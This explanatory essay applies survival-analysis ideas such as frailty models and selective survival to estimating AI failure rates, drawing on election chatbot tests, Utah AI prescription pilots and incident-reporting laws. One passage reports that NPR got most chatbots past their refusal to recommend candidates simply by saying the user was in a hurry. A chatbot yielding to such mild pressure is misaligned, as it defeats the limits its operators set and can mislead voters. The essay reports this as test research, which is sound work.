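A deployment with no incidents has an estimated frailty of 1.11 / 3.11 = 0.36, so its forecast for next year is about 0.7 incidents. The worst deployment had 12 incidents, but its forecast is only 8.4, because some of the 12 were probably bad luck. Next year's counts would test these forecasts.

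The extra variance could have other causes. Some deployments may have been used more, or some operators may have reported more of their incidents. One failure can also cause another, for example when a hasty repair introduces a new fault. Incident dates would help check for this, since bursts suggest that failures trigger each other, while incidents spread through the year fit a lasting weakness better.

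Groups with a shared frailty can help even if each unit fails only once. Suppose every operator runs two deployments with the same frailty because the same staff oversee both. Under the gamma model, when one fails, the failure rate of the other is 1 + v times what it would be if the first had survived that moment. The three values of v that fitted the same curve earlier (0, 0.5 and 1) give ratios of 1, 1.5 and 2, so data on pairs could distinguish them.

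Pairs of deployments show only the frailty they share, so the estimate would miss differences between two deployments with the same operator. A shared outage could also make two otherwise unrelated deployments fail together, and the analyst might mistake this for shared frailty.

### The shape of the hidden differences

The gamma distribution is convenient, but real frailty may not follow it. In 1984, James Heckman and Burton Singer studied how long people stay unemployed and found that their estimates of the factors involved changed considerably when they assumed a different distribution for the hidden differences between people.

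Suppose, for example, that five sevenths of the 100 deployments average 0.8 incidents a year and the rest average 5. This mixture has the same mean and variance as the gamma model with v = 0.9, and chance could explain the differences between its predictions and the counts in the table. But the two models have different implications.

| | Gamma frailty | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for a deployment with no incidents | 0.7 | 0.8 |
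| Forecast for the deployment with 12 incidents | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of deployments averaging less than one incident every two years | about 20% | none |

The choice between the two models hardly affects forecasts for the best deployments, but it does affect the forecast for the worst one. A buyer hoping to find a nearly trouble-free deployment would also reach opposite conclusions from the two models.

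Heckman and Singer proposed using the data to choose a small number of groups, with their sizes and rates, instead of assuming a particular curve. In their simulations, this method estimated the effects of measured traits well but recovered the hidden distribution poorly. It is therefore better suited to testing whether a lesion or a monitoring tool matters than to estimating what share of AI deployments is fragile. More years of data on the same deployments would help estimate that share, because each deployment's own average would gradually become clear.

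### Simulating possible histories

McFadden and colleagues propose using agent-based models to study the processes that leave no record in a cemetery. In these models, simulated people are born, fall ill, develop lesions and die according to rules. The researcher chooses each person's frailty, and so can compare the simulated population's true health with the health inferred from its cemetery.

The researcher then runs a parameter sweep, repeating the simulation with different values for the unknowns, separately and in combination. The researcher can reject a history if it produces a cemetery unlike the real one at every plausible value. Histories that produce a similar cemetery remain possible.

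In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, the monthly failure rate fell from 0.050 at launch to 0.014 after 75 months. An analyst can try different combinations of frailty variance and steady improvement, using the gamma formula instead of simulating each deployment. Three different combinations match both rates.

| Monthly fall in each deployment's risk | Frailty variance v | Still running after 75 months, out of 1,000 |
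|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 0 | 120 |
| 1.0% | 0.26 | 134 |
| None | 0.69 | 156 |

The sweep rules out an improvement of 3% a month. Improvement at that pace would have lowered the failure rate to about 0.005 even if all deployments were alike, and differences in frailty would have lowered it further. The sweep also rules out a history with neither improvement nor differences in frailty. The two recorded rates are not enough to tell the three remaining histories apart, but a count of the deployments still running could help.

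That count helps only because the model assumes steady improvement. Without that assumption, any value of v could again fit the record. Bioarchaeologists call this equifinality, and McFadden and colleagues consider it the central problem of the osteological paradox.

Simulations can also test statistical methods, as Anderson and DeWitte did with survival analysis. Simulations are more reliable for this than for reconstructing the past, because a method that gives the wrong answer in a simple simulated population needs correcting even if no real population was like it.

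McFadden and colleagues recommend building several competing models when reconstructing the past, because a model can reproduce the evidence and still be wrong. They also suggest using simulations to set the starting probabilities in a Bayesian analysis, so that uncertainty about the hidden variables carries through to the results. But a simulation can test only the explanations its builders include. If a model of AI deployments left out changes in media coverage, an analyst could wrongly attribute a fall in recorded failures to better engineering, even after testing many parameter values.

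## What can be observed in AI systems that a cemetery cannot show?

Bioarchaeologists need models and simulations because nobody can examine the living population of a medieval town. Most AI systems that worry people are still running, so researchers can question them, operators can log how often people use them, and both can deliberately try to make them fail. In other ways AI systems are harder to study than skeletons, since an operator can hide failures or change a system without renaming it, and many copies of one model can fail for the same reason.

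### Testing systems that are still running

In October 2026, before the US midterm elections, researchers asked seven chatbots and AI search tools common voter questions. Innovating for the Public Good (2026), the nonprofit that commissioned the test, reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

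The researchers could count these errors even if no voter noticed them and no journalist wrote about them. They also counted the correct answers, so they had the denominator that incident databases lack.

The 13.9% depends on the questions they asked, which covered 63 close races and took their wording from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions. It also depends on what counts as an error. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated, but an incomplete answer may contain nothing false.

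The overall rate also depends on which chatbots people use. Innovating for the Public Good found errors or outdated facts in a third of Claude's answers about voting, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The simple average is 23%. If, hypothetically, 90% of voters' questions went to ChatGPT and 5% to each of the other two, 12% of the answers would contain errors or outdated facts.

A chatbot's measured error rate also falls if it declines questions it would have got wrong. In an invented example, a chatbot that would answer 14 of 100 questions wrongly refuses 10 of those 14. Its error rate falls from 14% to 4.4%, or 4 errors in 90 answers. This can be seen as selective survival among answers rather than deployments. A tester can detect it by counting refusals. In the election test, 32% of voting questions in Spanish led to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with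 14% of the same questions in English.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected to part of the test because it used an interface for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's answers through that interface against those on the website and found them comparable. Other researchers could check this by asking the same questions on the website, although Claude may have changed since October.

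Testers can also provoke failures. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reports for NPR that chatbots were recommending candidates. NPR tried five chatbots with three invented voters, and all five at first declined to recommend a candidate. According to Bot Mutiny, NPR got around most of the refusals by telling the chatbots that the user was in a hurry. After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and conservative voters a list of candidates.

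OpenAI objected that most voters do not use ChatGPT this way. That is a fair reason not to treat the result as a failure rate, but NPR did show that mild pressure was enough to defeat the safeguard. Estimating how often this happens also requires usage data. Anthropic said that about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in a September sample included a request for advice on how to vote. If that figure is right, this kind of failure could affect at most about one Claude conversation in 10,000.

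Withdrawn systems can sometimes also be tested, if someone keeps a copy. An operator could put the same questions to its retired and current versions and compare the answers directly. This suggestion is an inference from the skeletal problem. A stored model may behave differently from the system that failed, because a deployment also includes its instructions, its data and the staff who check its outputs.

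### From full review to a sample

Utah has approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI system writes initial prescriptions for acne (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions without prior approval and a physician reviews them daily. In the third stage, physicians review only a weekly sample.

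Suppose that 2% of the prescriptions contain an error, that the third-stage sample is a random 5%, and that reviewers recognise every error they see. (All three assumptions are invented.)

| Per 100 prescriptions | Full review | Random 5% sample |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 2 | 2 |
| Prescriptions reviewed | 100 | 5 |
| Errors found, on average | 2 | 0.1 |
| Errors found / share reviewed | 2 / 1 = 2 | 0.1 / 0.05 = 2 |

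The number of errors found falls by 95%, although the system's accuracy has not changed. Patients are worse off, because a physician stopped both errors in the first stage and now both reach a patient. Dividing the number of errors found by the share reviewed gives the correct rate.

This is the inverse-probability weighting described earlier, except that the pilot's designers choose the inclusion probability instead of estimating it. Each error in the sample stands for 20. The calculation works only if the sample is random. If physicians mostly reviewed cases in which a patient had complained, the weight of 20 would be too high.

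A small sample is also less precise. After 10,000 prescriptions, a 5% sample would include 500 reviews and about 10 errors. The estimated error rate would be 2%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 3.7%. Full review of only 100 patients is even less informative, because a system with a 2% error rate has a 13% chance of making no errors in the first 100.

In another Utah pilot, the company Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The AI must match physicians' judgment on more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. After that, physicians review a random sample each month.

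The first threshold allows at most four disagreements. If physicians would disagree with 3% of a system's decisions in the long run, it would have a 13% chance of passing. It would then have almost no chance of passing the second stage, which allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000. The staged design therefore limits how long a mediocre system can benefit from early luck.

Agreement is informative only to the extent that the reviewers are careful. In a third pilot, Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal.

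The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that their judgment generally matched the system's over the first five months, but that the sample was small. Utah has started an independent review, which is a sensible precaution because sampling cannot correct for lenient reviewers. If reviewers recognised only half of the errors, a true error rate of 2% would look like 1% whether they checked every case or a 5% sample.

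### Hidden failures and changing systems

Unlike the people buried in a cemetery, an AI operator may gain from how its safety record is interpreted. The operator usually controls the logs, decides which figures to publish and employs the people who classify failures. The robotaxi company Cruise, as described earlier, did not fully report a crash to its regulator even though the law required it.

Random sampling protects against selective deletion only if the operator cannot alter the list from which an auditor draws the sample. If an operator has 10,000 logged cases, including 200 failures, and deletes 100 of the failures before the audit, even a random sample will point to a failure rate of about 1% instead of 2%.

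A system can also change between two measurements, as the AI tools in the election test did within a few months. Over the whole study, they cited social media more often than candidates' campaign websites, but in October they cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as social media. Anthropic says it recently updated Claude's default instructions on requests for voting advice, and Microsoft says it has improved Copilot's answers about elections. October's error rates may therefore already be out of date.

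Unlike an excavated thighbone, a chatbot can change between measurements, so its error rate needs a date and, if possible, a version. Researchers can repeat the same questions at regular intervals, and a sudden shift in the answers shows roughly when the system changed. An incident record seldom contains enough comparable failures to date a change this way.

### Copies that fail together

A thousand deployments of one model have much more in common than a thousand medieval villagers did. An error in the model or a faulty update can affect every deployment at once, so counting each one as independent evidence exaggerates how much anyone knows about the failure rate.

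Statisticians describe the problem with an effective sample size, which is the number of independent units that would give an equally precise average. If n units have a correlation of ρ between every pair, then

effective sample = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 1,000 deployments and a correlation ρ of 0.1 (an invented value), the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1) ≈ 9.9. Adding more copies would barely increase it, because it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10.

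If each deployment has a 2% chance of failing in a given month and the correlation between failures is 0.1, then when one deployment fails, each of the others has about a 12% chance of failing in the same month.

This could happen if about 1% of the deployments fail in most months, but a faulty update raises that to 21% in one month in 20, on average. The long-run average is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21% = 2%. An analyst who watched all 1,000 deployments for a year would have a 54% chance of seeing no bad month, and in that case would estimate the failure rate at about half its true value. To do better, the analyst would have to watch for longer or include deployments of unrelated models.

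Shared faults also have advantages. A fault that causes hundreds of failures is likely to appear in even a small random sample, and the developer may be able to repair every copy with one update, whereas physicians have to treat each patient with a weak heart separately.

### What companies must report today

Few laws require companies to report AI failures in general, and Mengesha and colleagues find the existing duties narrow and fragmented. The EU's rules distinguish between high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, and general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" because of their capabilities or reach. The two American state laws apply only to a few developers of the most advanced models.

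| Law | Who has the duty | What it covers | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, reported to the EU's AI Office | Since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents, reported to national authorities | Originally August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Collecting and analysing data on systems in use | Originally August 2026 |
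| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Much the same events as SB 53 | From 2027 |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, on which Articles 72 and 73 depend, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Even on the original timetable, providers would have been reporting under Article 73 for only about four months by December 2026.

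These laws mostly produce counts of serious incidents but no exposure data. The EU's reports also go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that none is required to combine them. Neither American law would cover a chatbot that gave a voter the wrong registration deadline.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a survey of systems still in use, because it requires providers to collect data on their systems after launch. But it does not specify a method of analysis, so two providers could comply and still produce failure rates that aren't comparable.

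Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with a duty to report AI incidents as of May 2026. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts China, where a 2023 regulation requires companies to report "illegal content" to the government. The disagreement is largely about definitions, since illegal content may not have harmed anyone and much harmful content is legal. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define the main terms and prepare for federal incident reporting. McGregor expects its terms and thresholds to be politically difficult.

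### Registers, reports and audits

A deployment register would supply the population at risk most directly. It would need to record each deployment's operator, purpose, model version, start and end dates, reason for ending and some measure of use. The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices does part of this, but it gives clearance dates and not the amount of use. A register would not reveal failures by itself, but analysts could combine it with failure data to calculate failure rates by deployment age and check whether the worst systems were dropping out.

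Mandatory reports would add the most serious failures. A company could not legally withhold an event above the reporting threshold, but the reports would leave out everything below it. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends adding voluntary reports from organisations and reports from the public. It found that healthcare's reliance on voluntary reporting had led to missing incidents and to data that analysts could not compare. It also recommends an independent board to investigate the causes of major AI incidents, as such boards do in transport.

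The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for confidential reports of near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers, technicians and other staff. Wei and Heim explain that such programmes are meant for learning, and that people stop reporting to a regulator if they expect a fine. They therefore suggest separate systems for learning from failures and for holding companies responsible.

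Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the aviation authority's reporting systems. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute, and air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total. AI companies would probably find this reporting rate hard to match. A pilot who hits a bird knows it happened and has little reason to feel guilty, whereas the operator of an AI system may never notice a biased credit decision and could face a lawsuit if it does notice.

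Even excellent near-miss reporting would not produce a reliable failure rate, since the number of reports also depends on how willing people are to make them. A random audit avoids this problem because the auditor chooses the cases.

Suppose a register lists 5,000 deployments and an auditor examines 200 of them at random. The auditor finds serious failures in 12, of which the operators had reported only three. The best estimate is that 12 / 200 × 5,000 = 300 deployments had serious failures, with a 95% interval of about 160 to 510. The operators appear to have reported a quarter of these failures, although with only 12 cases the true share could be from about 5% to 57%.

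An audit of this kind would measure the inclusion probability that other corrections have to assume. The audit depends on the register, since an auditor cannot draw a random sample from a population that nobody has listed, so the two should be adopted together. Near-miss reports can then help explain the failures that the audit counts.

### Cost, privacy and lawsuits

Reviewing AI outputs takes skilled people's time, which a small operator may struggle to afford, but sampling reduces the time needed. The precision of an estimated failure rate depends almost entirely on how many cases reviewers examine, so a random 500 cases from a million are nearly as informative as a random 500 from 10,000. At five minutes each (an invented figure), 500 reviews would take about 42 hours.

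The objection is much stronger for rare disasters. If one case in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a sample of 500 has a 95% chance of containing no such case. Reviewers would need about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing one. Mandatory reports are better suited to these events, as long as the harm is severe enough for somebody to notice.

Audits also raise privacy problems, because people tell chatbots about their health, their families and their crimes. Researchers can avoid reading anyone's messages by asking the chatbot their own questions, as the election test did, but such a test cannot measure how often real users ask them. An auditor could read a random sample of conversations inside the company and take away only the counts. Users might reasonably object to that, particularly if the conversations concern suicide. A regulator could limit such audits to the harms that scripted questions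 measure poorly.

The most serious obstacle is probably the fear that a record of harm will become evidence in a lawsuit. McGregor reports that in March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about two thousand similar cases were pending.

McGregor suggests that companies have their own lawyers translate incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make products safer, but if companies keep only the requirements, outsiders will be no better able to count the failures. McGregor also advises governments to begin with security incidents, where reporting is less controversial. That is politically realistic, but the resulting record would contain many cyberattacks and few biased decisions, and readers could easily mistake the difference in counts for a difference in risk.

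Legal protection for reports could reduce companies' fear of lawsuits, but it could also leave victims without evidence. Utah's pilots offer one compromise. The state waives some enforcement by its licensing division, and Legion must send it monthly reports on renewals, disagreements with physicians, complaints and harm to patients. Patients keep their right to sue. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also preserves legal remedies for anyone Nolla Health's system physically harms. The bargain works because these companies need the state's permission to let software prescribe drugs. A company whose chatbot answers questions about voter registration needs no such permission, so a state has less to offer it for its failure data.
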